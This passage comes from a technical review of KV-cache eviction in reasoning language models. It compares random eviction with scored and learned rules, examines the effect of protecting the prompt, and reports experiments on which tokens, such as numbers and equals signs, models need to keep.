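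| Accuracy of Qwen3-4B (%) | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME (both years) | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 93.9 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 46.2 | 80.7 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 50.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 37.1 | 71.2 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 70.0 |
| TriAttention | 86.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 75.5 |
| Random, prompt protected | 87.4 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 74.4 |

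Random eviction beats every scored rule in three of the five columns and comes close to the best in the other two. It still scores 2.4 to 6.5 points below the full cache, and on MATH-500 the average trace grows from 5,300 tokens to 7,100.

Wang and colleagues made 60 comparisons between random eviction and a scored rule across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. Random eviction was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one, on code with Qwen3-32B. They didn't correct for the number of tests, so chance could produce a loss or two. On Qwen3-14B, however, 3 of the 20 comparisons favored a scored rule, which is harder to attribute to chance.

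The 31 wins also make random eviction look stronger than it is, because SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE can evict the prompt. TriAttention is the fairest comparison because, like random eviction, it protects the prompt. Across all four models, the 20 differences between the two methods range from −2.8 to +2.9 points and average zero. Random eviction averages 0.3 points higher on Qwen3-4B and 1.1 higher on Phi-4-reasoning, but 0.8 lower on the 14B model and 0.7 lower on the 32B model. The two methods perform about equally, but Wang and colleagues didn't run a formal test of equivalence.

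### How much of the difference comes from the prompt

Wang and colleagues ran each rule with and without a guarantee that the prompt stays in the cache, to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of protecting the prompt. The table shows accuracy without and with the guarantee. The recency window keeps only the newest tokens.

| Rule | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (%) | Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, MATH-500 (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond (%) |
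| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SnapKV | 70.3 → 82.9 | 36.9 → 49.2 | 84.4 → 88.9 | 44.2 → 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 → 81.2 | 48.2 → 47.1 | 90.9 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 65.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 → 81.2 | 46.1 → 47.0 | 85.3 → 89.5 | 56.2 → 66.4 |
| Recency window | 24.6 → 84.3 | 9.3 → 51.9 | 66.5 → 88.4 | 32.3 → 65.8 |
| Random | 45.9 → 87.4 | 23.1 → 53.0 | 75.9 → 91.0 | 43.4 → 67.8 |

Protecting the prompt almost doubles the accuracy of random eviction on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, from 45.9% to 87.4%. A short calculation shows why it needs the protection. At each eviction, a head keeps 1,024 of 1,088 entries, or 94%. A trace of 5,300 tokens goes through about 67 evictions, so the chance that a head still holds a given prompt token at the end is

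$$\left(\frac{1024}{1088}\right)^{67} \approx 0.017.$$

Old reasoning tokens disappear from the cache at the same rate as the question's tokens, but the model can work without them. The question is different because the model may never restate it.

The more of the prompt a scored rule had been losing, the more it gains when all prompt tokens are guaranteed to be kept. Without that guarantee, Wang and colleagues found that the average head held 11–22% of the prompt tokens under SnapKV, 20–29% under VaSE and 26–67% under R-KV. SnapKV gains up to 22.5 points from the guarantee, while R-KV gains at most 1.9. With the guarantee, the three rules score within 2.2 points of one another in every column.

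The protected rules nearly match random eviction on Phi-4-reasoning, as they should if their scores were merely useless, but they stay 4 to 6 points below it on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on code, contest mathematics and the 32B model, and none of the 27 protected results for these three rules beat random eviction. Ranking tokens therefore seems to do harm in some settings, and the cause is still unclear.

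In Prefix Sliding, Muennighoff and colleagues use a recency window with a protected prompt. This rule scores 1.1 to 3.1 points below random eviction. Random eviction also favors recent tokens, since older tokens have had to survive more draws, but it keeps a small sample of the older ones. Keeping that sample seems to add a few points in these four settings.

According to Wang and colleagues, losing the prompt also explains why controls that ignored content did badly in two earlier studies, the comparison of eviction rules by Liu and colleagues and *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (Yuan, Shen and Zhang, 2026). *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* reports that accuracy falls to 0–2.5% when software permanently evicts half the cache, and proposes moving tokens to the computer's ordinary memory instead.

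Wang and colleagues base this explanation on their own before-and-after runs. It fits the result for StreamingLLM, which reserves space for only four prompt tokens and scored 6% on GSM8K with 128 entries in the study by Liu and colleagues. SnapKV-D's score of 72% in the same test fits less well, because SnapKV kept less of the prompt than any other scored rule in the logs from *Random Attention*. However, the two studies used different models and budgets, so the logs may not apply to the results from Liu and colleagues.

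### Why the reasoning survives

A value in the trace can exist in many copies. The model may state it several times, and every key-value head in a layer stores its own version of each statement. Suppose the model states a value $m$ times, a layer has $H$ heads, and each copy survives with probability $p$. Each copy disappears with probability $1-p$. If the losses are independent, all $mH$ copies disappear with probability $(1-p)^{mH}$, so the chance that at least one survives is

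$$1-(1-p)^{mH}.$$

The survival probability $p$ falls with age. With 1,024 entries and no allowance for the prompt, it is $(1024/1088)^n$ after $n$ evictions. For a layer with eight heads, this gives:

| Age of the statements | Survival of one copy | Stated once | Stated 3 times | Stated 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,500 tokens (23 evictions) | 25% | 90% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
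| About 3,100 tokens (49 evictions) | 5% | 34% | 71% | 98% |
| About 4,900 tokens (76 evictions) | 1% | 8% | 21% | 55% |

A recent statement therefore makes survival much more likely than several old ones do. One statement made 1,500 tokens ago gives a 90% chance of survival, while ten made 4,900 tokens ago give 55%. When the statements differ in age, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the formula becomes $1-\prod_j (1-p_j)^H$.

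The logs can be used to test the assumption that heads lose their copies independently. Under random eviction on MATH-500, a single head held 18.8% of the tokens that were 1,000 to 2,000 positions old. With $m=1$ and $H=8$, the formula predicts that 81% of these tokens remain in at least one head, and the measured figure was 77.6%. Part of the small gap arises because $p$ varies over that age range.

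The assumption that heads choose tokens independently fails when a rule leads them to keep similar tokens. Under TriAttention, a single head held 12.7% of the tokens in this age range. With independent choices, the share held by at least one head would have been 66%. It was 19.9%, so the heads were keeping nearly the same tokens.

Successive statements of a value aren't independent either. A model can't copy a value it can no longer read, so losing the value early may prevent later restatements. Conversely, the model keeps restating a value it uses constantly. The formula treats the number of statements $m$ as fixed, but it depends on which earlier statements have survived.

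The formula also overestimates how often a value stays usable, because it counts a single surviving copy as enough. In the planted-fact experiment, success rose from 3% with the best single head to 60% with the best two and 99% with all eight. In the first row of the table, a value stated once has a 90% chance of surviving in at least one head but only a 63% chance of surviving in two or more. Those heads also have to be useful, and only three of the eight hold a usable trace of the fact on their own.

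However, the surviving tokens don't need to form a readable passage. Wang and colleagues split the planted sentence's tokens among attention heads so that no head held two consecutive tokens. The model still produced the value in 33% of trials, compared with 39% when the same amount of the sentence survived intact.

They found something similar on real MATH-500 traces when they kept random blocks of consecutive tokens instead of scattered ones. Accuracy held steady as the blocks grew from 1 token to 64 and fell only at 256. At that size, a head with a budget of 1,024 tokens holds four blocks. A head with a budget of 512 holds two, and accuracy was lower with that budget. Accuracy seems to depend on how many separate places in the trace a head can read from.

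When text was deleted, by contrast, keeping random sentences preserved far more accuracy than keeping random tokens. Keeping scattered tokens may do less harm in the cache because other heads still hold the neighboring tokens. The model also computed each remaining state while the neighboring text was still there.

Copies in different heads clearly help with a planted fact, but they made almost no difference on MATH-500. When Wang and colleagues made every head keep the same random tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 87.1% with 1,024 entries, compared with 87.4% when each head drew its own. With 512 entries, it scored 78.8% and 78.9%. They infer that repetition in the text is the main explanation, but they haven't measured how often a model uses a value it last stated long ago. The model may also recompute lost values, which would fit the longer traces, or read them indirectly from later states.

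### Where random eviction falls short

If repetition protects the reasoning trace when tokens are evicted, the model should be more likely to lose a fact it sees only once. Wang and colleagues tested this by stating a passcode once and asking the model for it after 57 evictions.

| Rule | Passcode recovered |
| --- | --- |
| R-KV | 83.6% |
| VaSE | 34.4% |
| TriAttention | 1.6% |
| SnapKV | 0.4% |
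| Random | 0% |

The formula predicts that random eviction will fail. After 57 evictions with 1,024 entries, one head's copy of a token has about a 3% chance of surviving. The token has a 23% chance of remaining in at least one of eight heads and a 2.5% chance of remaining in two or more, but the model needs every token of the passcode.

R-KV probably does well because it penalizes keys that resemble others in the cache, and a passcode resembles little else in a mathematical argument. Scoring tokens can therefore preserve information that random selection loses. TriAttention, the strongest scored rule on the benchmarks, almost never keeps the passcode, which suggests that the benchmark tasks seldom depend on a fact stated once and needed much later. A combined rule could reserve a few places in the cache for unusual tokens and fill the rest at random, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested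 one.

Code is the only kind of task on which choosing tokens by score beat random eviction at more than one model size. On LiveCodeBench, TriAttention beat random eviction by 2.3 points with Qwen3-14B and 2.8 points with Qwen3-32B. The 32B model also wrote 44% more tokens under random eviction than under TriAttention. LiveCodeBench prompts average 557 tokens, about six times as many as MATH-500 prompts. The longest take up half of the 3,072-entry budget, which leaves random eviction only the other half for reasoning.

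Long prompts can't be the whole explanation, because TriAttention protects them too. Programs often define a name or an interface once and use it much later, which would make them more like the passcode test. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't tested it.

The timing of eviction may matter even when a trace is repetitive. *AbridgeKV* (2026) divides the cache into blocks of 512 tokens and, as a control, cuts each finished block to 128. Whether those 128 were chosen by recency, at random or by accumulated attention, the model scored 7 to 20 points lower than with the full cache. Random Attention also keeps about a quarter of the trace, but it removes tokens gradually. With 1,024 entries, a head still holds over 60% of the tokens written 512 positions earlier. This difference in timing could explain some of the larger loss in *AbridgeKV*'s control.

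### The case for scoring

*Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (VaSE) gives the clearest evidence that some tokens need to stay in the cache. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the range of each value vector, which is its largest number minus its smallest. Qwen3-4B scored 88.4% on GSM8K with the full cache. With the cache limited to 512 entries, it scored 53.2% under random eviction and 14.3% when the states with the largest ranges were evicted.

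VaSE reserves a quarter of the budget for large-range states and fills the rest by sampling in proportion to recent attention. On the same test, SnapKV scored 64.3%. Reserving 16 places for large-range states raised this to 73.3%, and reserving 256 raised it to 80.5%. Reserving 16 to 64 places for random states instead left it at 63–66%, so the gain depended on which states were kept. Replacing SnapKV's strict ranking with sampling also raised its accuracy, to 70.9%.

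Chang and colleagues' random baseline could evict prompt tokens, so its 53.2% is weak evidence about random eviction of the trace alone. When both rules protected the prompt, VaSE scored 1.4 to 6.2 points below random eviction in the four settings of the before-and-after table. VaSE significantly beat random eviction once in *Random Attention*, by 2.6 points on AIME with Qwen3-14B. These results don't contradict the 14.3%, because a model can depend on large-range states as a group, and random eviction would still leave some of them in the cache.

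TriAttention starts from the way these models encode position. They rotate each query and key vector by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two vectors depends on how far apart the tokens are. *TriAttention* (2026) finds that, before the rotation, most heads' queries point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The method replaces future queries with their average and estimates a key's attention score at distance $\Delta$ as

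$$S(k,\Delta)=\sum_f \lVert \bar q_f\rVert\,\lVert k_f\rVert \cos(\omega_f\Delta+\phi_f).$$

Here $f$ runs over pairs of dimensions, each of which rotates at its own speed $\omega_f$. The vectors $\bar q_f$ and $k_f$ are the average query and the cached key in that pair, and $\phi_f$ is the angle between them. The method averages $S$ over many future distances and adds a term for the length of the key. The text used to compute the average query has little effect on accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 when that text was the HTML of Google's homepage and 46.7% when it was chat data.

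With the cache limited to 2,048 entries, Qwen3-8B scored 32.9% on AIME 2025 under TriAttention, 20.0% under SnapKV and 17.5% under R-KV. It scored 40.8% with the full cache. In another test, the model had to simulate a depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can and then backtracks. When the search grew from 14 to 16 steps, R-KV's accuracy fell from about 61% to 31%, while TriAttention's stayed level with the full cache's.

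Both tests have the same weakness, which is that TriAttention protects the prompt and R-KV doesn't. In the search task the prompt describes the graph, so R-KV can discard part of that description. The paper *TriAttention* also has no random baseline. Wang and colleagues later tested one that keeps the prompt, and it matched TriAttention on average.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightKV*, train a small network to score cached tokens instead of designing a score by hand. They record how much attention each cached token in finished traces gets later on, and the network learns to predict the resulting ranking from a token's key, value and past attention. They then use reinforcement learning to penalize evictions that make the language model much worse at predicting tokens it had been fairly confident about. The language model itself doesn't change.

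The rankings made with hindsight show how much a good choice of tokens could help. With 1,024 entries, keeping the tokens that later get the most attention raised Qwen3-4B's prediction error on its traces by 7%, while H2O, SnapKV and R-KV raised it by 27–48%. The trained score is computed before that later attention is known, but using it to choose tokens still gave 54.5% on AIME 2024 with 1,024 entries, compared with 44.8% for R-KV with 2,048.

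The main comparison in *ForesightKV* has no random baseline, and Wang and colleagues tested only rules that need no training. The two studies can be roughly compared for Qwen3-4B with 2,048 cache entries on GPQA. ForesightKV reached 51.3% accuracy, and random eviction with a protected prompt reached 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Each result is 94% of the full-cache accuracy in its own study. But the set-ups differ enough that R-KV reached 40.0% in one study and 48.2% in the other. Learned scores may still have an advantage at 1,024 entries, where ForesightKV reached 45.2% and R-KV 23.0%.

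*ForesightKV* also reports a result that seems to count against random eviction. Sampling evictions from the whole cache, with probabilities based on the learned scores, gave 16.5% on AIME 2024. Strict ranking gave 46.0%, and sampling only among the lowest-scoring tokens gave 51.7%. But the method protects only the newest tokens, so sampling from the whole cache could evict the AIME question itself.

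Another argument for scoring is that attention measures how often the model reads a token but not how much the token contributes when read. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AvoKV-E* by removing about 890 cached entries from five traces, one at a time, and measuring how much the predictions for the next eight tokens changed. They called an entry high-damage if this change was in the top tenth for its trace. Among entries with little attention but long value vectors, 10 of 43 (23%) were high-damage, compared with 9.6% of the other entries.

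This supports the idea that some rarely read values still matter, though the evidence comes from ten entries. Yu and colleagues' eviction rule gives value length a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.9 for redundancy. On MATH-500 with a distilled Llama-8B, removing the value term lowered the score by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and removing redundancy lowered it by 6 to 8. With 512 entries, the full rule scored 81.4% and R-KV scored 76.6%. However, Yu and colleagues ran R-KV with an importance weight of 0.1, which Wang and colleagues found to be 7 to 9 points worse than 0.5 on Qwen3-4B. AvoKV-E always keeps the first four entries and the newest 8 or 32, depending on the budget, so it can evict most of the prompt. The study did not test random eviction, with or without a protected prompt.

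Yu and colleagues also show that scores do contain information. Given one high-damage entry and one other, recent attention ranks the high-damage entry higher about 89% of the time and their full score 90%, compared with 50% for random numbers. A score can therefore predict well how much damage removing one entry will do over the next few tokens, yet be no better than chance at choosing which entries to keep for the next several thousand.

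*RoCoKV* (Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues, 2026) selects which cached tokens to read for one step at a time. It reads more tokens when the model is uncertain about its next word, and it lowers the scores of tokens that resemble recent text. The version built for vLLM, a program that serves language models, keeps the whole cache, so it performs sparse selection instead of eviction. The main results don't include a random baseline.

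Behnam and colleagues show that the choice of tokens matters a great deal at very small budgets. They let a distilled Llama-8B read only 128 cached tokens per step on AIME 2025. When RocketKV, an older method that estimates which tokens have the highest attention scores, chose the tokens, the model solved none of the problems. About 19% of RocketKV's picks were in the true top 128, compared with an expected 1.3% for a random draw from a 10,000-token trace. When the model read the true top 128 instead, it solved 16.7% of the problems, about half of its full-cache accuracy.

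## Are numbers and equations the tokens that matter most?

Text-deletion experiments mostly support keeping the numbers and equations in a mathematical trace, as long as the operators stay with the numbers. Someone who sees only "42 + 84 = 126", "126 × 4 = 504" and "504 − 5 = 499" can follow the whole calculation. But one eviction method that learned which cached tokens to keep often drops old numbers and keeps equals signs and words like "Thus".

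### Deleting a trace one token at a time

Singh and Hakkani-Tür rank the tokens of a trace with an algorithm they call greedy pruning. A language model, the pruner, receives a question, a complete trace and the answer. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. For each remaining token, compute the likelihood of the text without that token.
2. Delete the token whose removal leaves the likelihood highest.
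3. Stop if the trace has reached the target length. Otherwise, start again with the shortened trace.

The tokens that go first are the ones the model can most easily do without. Singh and Hakkani-Tür measure the likelihood in two ways. If $Q$ is the question, $R_K$ the remaining trace and $A$ the answer, the two objectives are

$$L_{\text{ANS}} = \log P(A \mid Q, R_K), \qquad L_{\text{JOINT}} = \log P(R_K, A \mid Q).$$

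The answer-only objective measures how well the remaining text supports the answer. The joint objective, which is the default, also measures how probable the remaining text is.

As a side effect, the joint objective favors keeping predictable tokens. The log-probability of a text is a sum with one term per token, so deleting a token also removes its own term. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later text by 1.5. The deletion also removes a term of −2.3, so the total rises by 0.8. Suppose another token had a probability of 0.99, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later text by only 0.5. Its own term was −0.01, so the total falls by 0.49. The algorithm deletes the first token, although the later text depended on it three times as much. Many digits and symbols in a worked calculation are very predictable, so they benefit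 from this effect.

To see what kinds of tokens survive pruning, Singh and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-5 mini sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K traces into six categories. When it labeled the same traces twice, the labels matched for more than 90% of tokens on average. The table shows the results under the joint objective, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the writer and the pruner.

| Category | Examples | Share kept, compared with uniform deletion |
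| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic mathematics | digits, operators, currency signs, equations | much higher |
| Narration of the reasoning | "first", "we need to", "so", step numbers | about the same |
| Names and objects | "Natalia", "wallet", "pages" | about the same |
| Grammar | articles, prepositions, punctuation, spaces | about the same |
| Arithmetic in words | "half", "twice", "remaining" | lower |
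| References | "she", "it", "they", "this" | much lower |

Symbolic mathematics stays longest, and pronouns and other references go first. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar order.

With the answer-only objective, symbols still stay longest and references still go early, but all six categories move closer to uniform deletion. This is likely because predictable tokens lose their advantage and because a finished trace usually states its answer. While that statement remains, deleting almost any other token hardly changes the answer's probability, so the order of deletion becomes partly arbitrary.

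In the student-training comparison described earlier, greedy pruning beat TokenSkip's scorer, total attention (H2O), surprisal and random deletion on GSM8K. It also did best on MATH, on MMLU-Pro (a test that covers many subjects), and when the student was Mistral-7B. Students trained on traces pruned to 70% of their tokens also wrote less, averaging 134 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 189 for students trained on full traces.

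By contrast, pruning by surprisal deletes the most predictable tokens first, so it removes numbers and symbols early and keeps narration. When little text remains, student models trained on the result do much worse, which suggests that the symbols matter for learning to solve these problems.

But keeping symbols isn't enough to make a good ranking. Like the stronger pruner, the weaker Llama-2-7B kept symbols longest and dropped references early, but its students were clearly less accurate. The two pruners differed mainly in other categories, with Llama-2-7B keeping more names and fewer grammatical words. TokenSkip's scorer came second on GSM8K even though it keeps symbols at about the same rate as names and arithmetic in words.

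A token's importance also changes as the trace shrinks. Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared how well scores from the current, partly pruned trace and scores from the complete trace predicted which tokens would be pruned next. The current scores predicted better, most clearly at intermediate lengths. Repeated values would produce this effect, because the last remaining copy of a value matters much more than a copy that still has duplicates.

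The deletion scores are closely related to attention. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network to predict them from the average attention each token receives from later tokens, measured separately for each attention head. After training on 200 GSM8K examples, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the true scores on 1,000 others. H2O adds up the same kind of attention over all heads, and students trained on its traces performed worse. The small network can instead learn which heads to rely on. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that only a few heads separate essential steps from redundant ones.

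Greedy pruning is too slow for long reasoning traces. Cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length takes 75 rounds and about 16,000 evaluations. The same cut to a 10,000-token trace would take more than 25 million evaluations, and each would be slower. Singh and Hakkani-Tür therefore used traces of up to about 500 tokens, written by instruction-tuned models instead of reasoning models. They kept only traces with correct answers, and they analyzed token categories only on GSM8K, where nearly all the content is arithmetic.

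### Numbers as plain text and as stored states

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, the source of the random-sentence results, also tests the importance of numbers in reasoning traces of up to 16,384 tokens. Choosing whole sentences by their share of digits helped little compared with choosing them at random. On AIME 2025, only Gemma-4-E4B clearly improved, averaging 0.88 of its full-trace accuracy instead of 0.78. The other five models changed by at most 0.05, and all six did worse on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles.

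With single tokens, the differences are much larger. One rule keeps only tokens that contain a digit. Others keep the lowest-entropy tokens, the highest-entropy tokens, or the lowest-entropy tokens that aren't numbers. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the lowest-entropy tokens preserved an average of 0.82 of full-trace accuracy, compared with 0.49 for random tokens. Numbers alone preserved 0.05, and the lowest-entropy tokens without numbers preserved none. So in plain text, the digits and the symbols around them are nearly useless without each other.

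In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). Given the 10% of tokens with the lowest entropy, a jumble of digits, plus signs and exponents, the model answered 27. Given only the numbers, which formed one long string of digits, it answered 729. The string contained "27" several times, but nothing marked it as the answer.

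These results also explain why low-entropy tokens looked important. Earlier work had disagreed about them. Li and colleagues found that low-entropy steps could be removed, but Huang and colleagues found that discarding high-entropy tokens could even raise accuracy. Digits tend to have low entropy because once the context requires a digit, there are only ten options. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.3 bits, compared with 10 bits for a thousand equally likely words, and the entropy is lower still in the middle of a calculation. A rule that keeps low-entropy tokens in a mathematical trace therefore keeps many numbers, and it loses its advantage when numbers are excluded.

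This explanation doesn't cover the two gpt-oss models. Their traces are also full of numbers, but low-entropy tokens did about as well as random ones on the AIME problems, or worse.

A further experiment separates the words from the information in their internal states. It uses activation patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the complete trace, and save every token's internal state at every layer.
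2. Choose the tokens to keep, such as all the numbers, and string them together between the prompt and the phrase "Therefore, the answer is".
3. Run the model on this short text, but at each kept token overwrite the new state with the saved one, in every layer.
4. Let the model write an answer of up to 64 tokens.

The model receives the same words as in the plain-text test, but the saved states can also carry information from the deleted text. This is similar to evicting all the other tokens at once, just before the answer, with every attention head keeping the same tokens.

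The table shows how much of the trace each rule had to keep to reach 90% of full-trace accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

| Tokens kept | Plain text | With saved states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | never reached 90% | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | never reached 90% | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

Numbers go from nearly useless to the best choice when their saved states are included, and 10–20% of the trace is then enough to restore almost all of the accuracy. Random tokens also improve a great deal, but a random third of a trace includes about a third of its numbers. The two rules that leave out most or all of the numbers need more than twice as much text as random selection. These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that the information is spread across the whole trace. On AIME, at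 least, the saved states at the numbers seem to contain much of what the model needs for its answer.

However, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so keeping all the numbers keeps every statement of the answer. The saved state of each such number may well mark it as the answer. The paper leaves these statements in, as it does in its random-sentence test, so the result may mainly show where the model can read off its answer. Patching in only the numbers that differ from the final answer would help settle this.

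The other benchmarks fit that suspicion. The next table gives the difference between numbers and random tokens, with saved states for both, averaged over all budgets. For comparison, random tokens preserved 0.78 to 0.95 of full-trace accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | ZebraLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
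| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.17 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.13 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.12 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.28 |

Selecting numbers works better than selecting random tokens for every model on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. On MATH-500, where an answer can be a fraction, a formula or an interval, it works better for only three of the six models. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is a letter, it works no better than random selection and usually slightly worse. On ZebraLogic it works much worse.

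Some of the shortfall on the last two benchmarks may arise because the random rule sometimes keeps more text. A trace about chemistry or a logic puzzle can contain too few numbers to fill the larger budgets. The samples are also small, with 50 to 100 questions from each benchmark other than AIME.

On AIME 2025, almost every model had close to zero accuracy when it could use only the saved states at line breaks, or only those at sentence endings. Li found that models reading a prompt stored the consequences of a rule mostly at later punctuation marks and line breaks. If reasoning traces worked the same way, the states at sentence endings should have been enough for an answer. These positions may still hold summaries, but the models couldn't produce the answer from them.

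### What learned eviction rules keep

Both kinds of experiment described so far start from a finished trace. *KVpop* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an eviction rule for use while the model is still writing. Each attention head always keeps the first four tokens and the newest 256. When a token is no longer among the newest 256, a small network scores it, and only the highest-scoring old tokens stay in the cache.

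The network learns to predict how much attention the token will get from then on. Its target for token $t$ is

$$m_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{d \,\ge\, t+w} \alpha_{d,t},$$

where $w$ is the length of the window, $\alpha_{d,t}$ is the attention weight that a later token $d$ gives to $t$, and $N_t$ is the number of such later tokens. Several query heads share each cached entry, so the method uses the highest value among them. The main version of the network also reads the 256 tokens after $t$ before it scores $t$. This helps with a problem that Yu and colleagues describe in mathematical traces, where some states get little attention at first and strong attention only later.

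These scores are averages over four sets of contest problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two rounds of HMMT), with 2,048 cache entries, an eighth of a 16,384-token sequence. DMS, another learned method, trains a keep-or-drop switch for each token.

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 45 | 43 |
| First tokens and recency window, model retrained | 33 | 29 |
| DMS | 40 | 36 |
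| KVpop | 44 | 43 |

KVpop preserves 97% of the 4B model's accuracy and all of the 8B model's, according to the results table. (The paper's introduction gives 94% and 99%.)

Hauzenberger and colleagues then looked at which tokens the rule keeps. In a heat map of 112 tokens from one mathematical trace, more heads, in more layers, keep "=", operation words such as "multiplies", and discourse markers such as "Thus" than keep purely numerical tokens. The first layer is an exception and keeps nearly everything. In a few more traces, the rule also tends to drop numbers and intermediate calculations once the model has used them nearby.

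This is weak evidence about token types. Hauzenberger and colleagues describe a few pictures and don't count how often each type is kept. They also retrained all the language model's weights along with the scoring network, so the model could learn to work without the numbers that the rule discards.

The training target may also put numbers at a disadvantage, because it measures average attention rather than importance. Suppose one later token gives a number an attention weight of 0.5 and the other 4,999 give it none, for an average of 0.0001. An equals sign that gets a weight of 0.0005 from every later token has an average five times as high. The rule would rank the equals sign higher, even if the answer depended on that single reading of the number. Still, KVpop's accuracy shows that the retrained models can usually do without the numbers it drops.

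Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, left the language model unchanged, which makes their results better evidence about what an existing model needs. Their method, TRIM-KV, adds a small network that gives each new token a retention score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, separately for every layer and key-value head. At step $t$ the token's score has decayed to

$$\beta_i^{\,t-i},$$

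and when the cache is full, the token with the lowest current value goes. The scores fade at very different speeds. After 1,000 steps, a token with $\beta = 0.999$ still has a score of 0.37, while one with $\beta = 0.99$ has 0.00004.

During training, the decaying scores scale down the attention weights. The network is trained to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones and to predict the next token of the training text, with a penalty when the scores add up to more than a set capacity. Unlike KVpop, it isn't trained on a target based on attention. Qwen3-4B scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 with 4,096 cache entries and 65.5% with the full cache. Bui and colleagues suggest that dropping uninformative tokens removes noise.

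In one AIME 2024 problem, about a woman who walks to a coffee shop, the first token and words from the problem statement, including "shop", "walk" and "minutes", had the highest scores when averaged over all layers and heads. Whitespace and punctuation had the lowest.

Individual heads depart from this average, though the examples here all come from a single problem. With room for 256 entries, one head in layer 32 kept mostly numbers and operators, and one in layer 9 kept the problem description. A head in layer 4 kept pronouns, prepositions and words such as "wait" and "let". A head in layer 27 kept mainly periods, which Bui and colleagues suggest may summarize the sentences before them.

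The high scores for the problem statement agree with the random-eviction experiments, in which protecting the prompt mattered more than any ranking of the trace. They also suggest that part of the advantage of learned rules comes from being able to keep the question. The retrained recency window in the KVpop comparison soon loses the question because it keeps only the first four tokens of the prompt. Neither *KVpop* nor *Cache What Lasts* includes a random baseline with a protected prompt, so we can't tell how much the choice of reasoning tokens adds.

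### Reading off an answer and continuing to reason

Singh and Hakkani-Tür's results conflict with KVpop's for digits, but not for symbols such as equals signs. Singh and Hakkani-Tür put digits, operators and equals signs in one category, while KVpop tends to drop digits and keep equals signs.

The tests also differ in what the model needs the digits for. Once a trace is finished, the model only has to find the answer, and in the running example "499" is enough. Partway through, it needs each result only until the next step has used it, unless it goes back to check. KVpop always keeps the newest 256 tokens available, which covers most of these uses. So numbers as a group can be the best place to find an answer, even if the model soon stops needing most of them.

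In *LazyEviction*, Zhang and colleagues show that some intermediate results and conditions from the problem lose attention and regain it after a long gap. *AbridgeKV* objects to eviction on the same grounds, arguing that past attention doesn't predict when a trace will reuse a result. A rule that drops old numbers should fail in such cases unless the model has restated the number or can compute it again. KVpop's scores suggest that the model usually can on contest problems, which is consistent with the random-eviction results of Wang and colleagues.

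The cache entry for an equals sign may also contain information about the result that follows it. A model predicts each token from the internal state of the token before it, so when it writes "126" after "42 + 84 =", the state of "=" must contain information about the result by the last layer, or at least about the first digit if the model writes one digit at a time. If some of that information is already in the keys and values of the upper layers, evicting "126" and keeping "=" loses less than it seems to. Experiments that delete tokens from the text would not show this, because in plain text an equals sign without its numbers carries no information about the result.

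No experiment here tests that idea directly, and the patching results are evidence against a strong version of it. Low-entropy tokens other than numbers include many operators, as in the cube problem. Even with the saved states of these tokens, the models needed 70% of the trace to reach 90% of full accuracy. The states of operators might still help a model continue a calculation without being enough for it to give the final answer.

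Outside mathematics, there is little evidence that any type of token matters most. In the patching results on GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, numbers aren't special, and no other type stands out. Hauzenberger and colleagues also tested their Qwen3-4B model, trained only on mathematics, on science questions and code. With 2,048 cache entries, it scored 56% on GPQA-Diamond (59% with the full cache) and 34% on LiveCodeBench (35% with the full cache). But StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and newest tokens, also scored 35% on LiveCodeBench without any retraining. The model hardly needed the tokens in between on that test, so its score can't show whether KVpop kept the right ones.

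## Can a model continue from its conclusions alone?

If "126" can replace "42 + 84", a model should be able to continue reasoning from its conclusions alone. Several teams have tested this, mostly by training models to write a conclusion after each stretch of work and then deleting the work.

### Traces made of results

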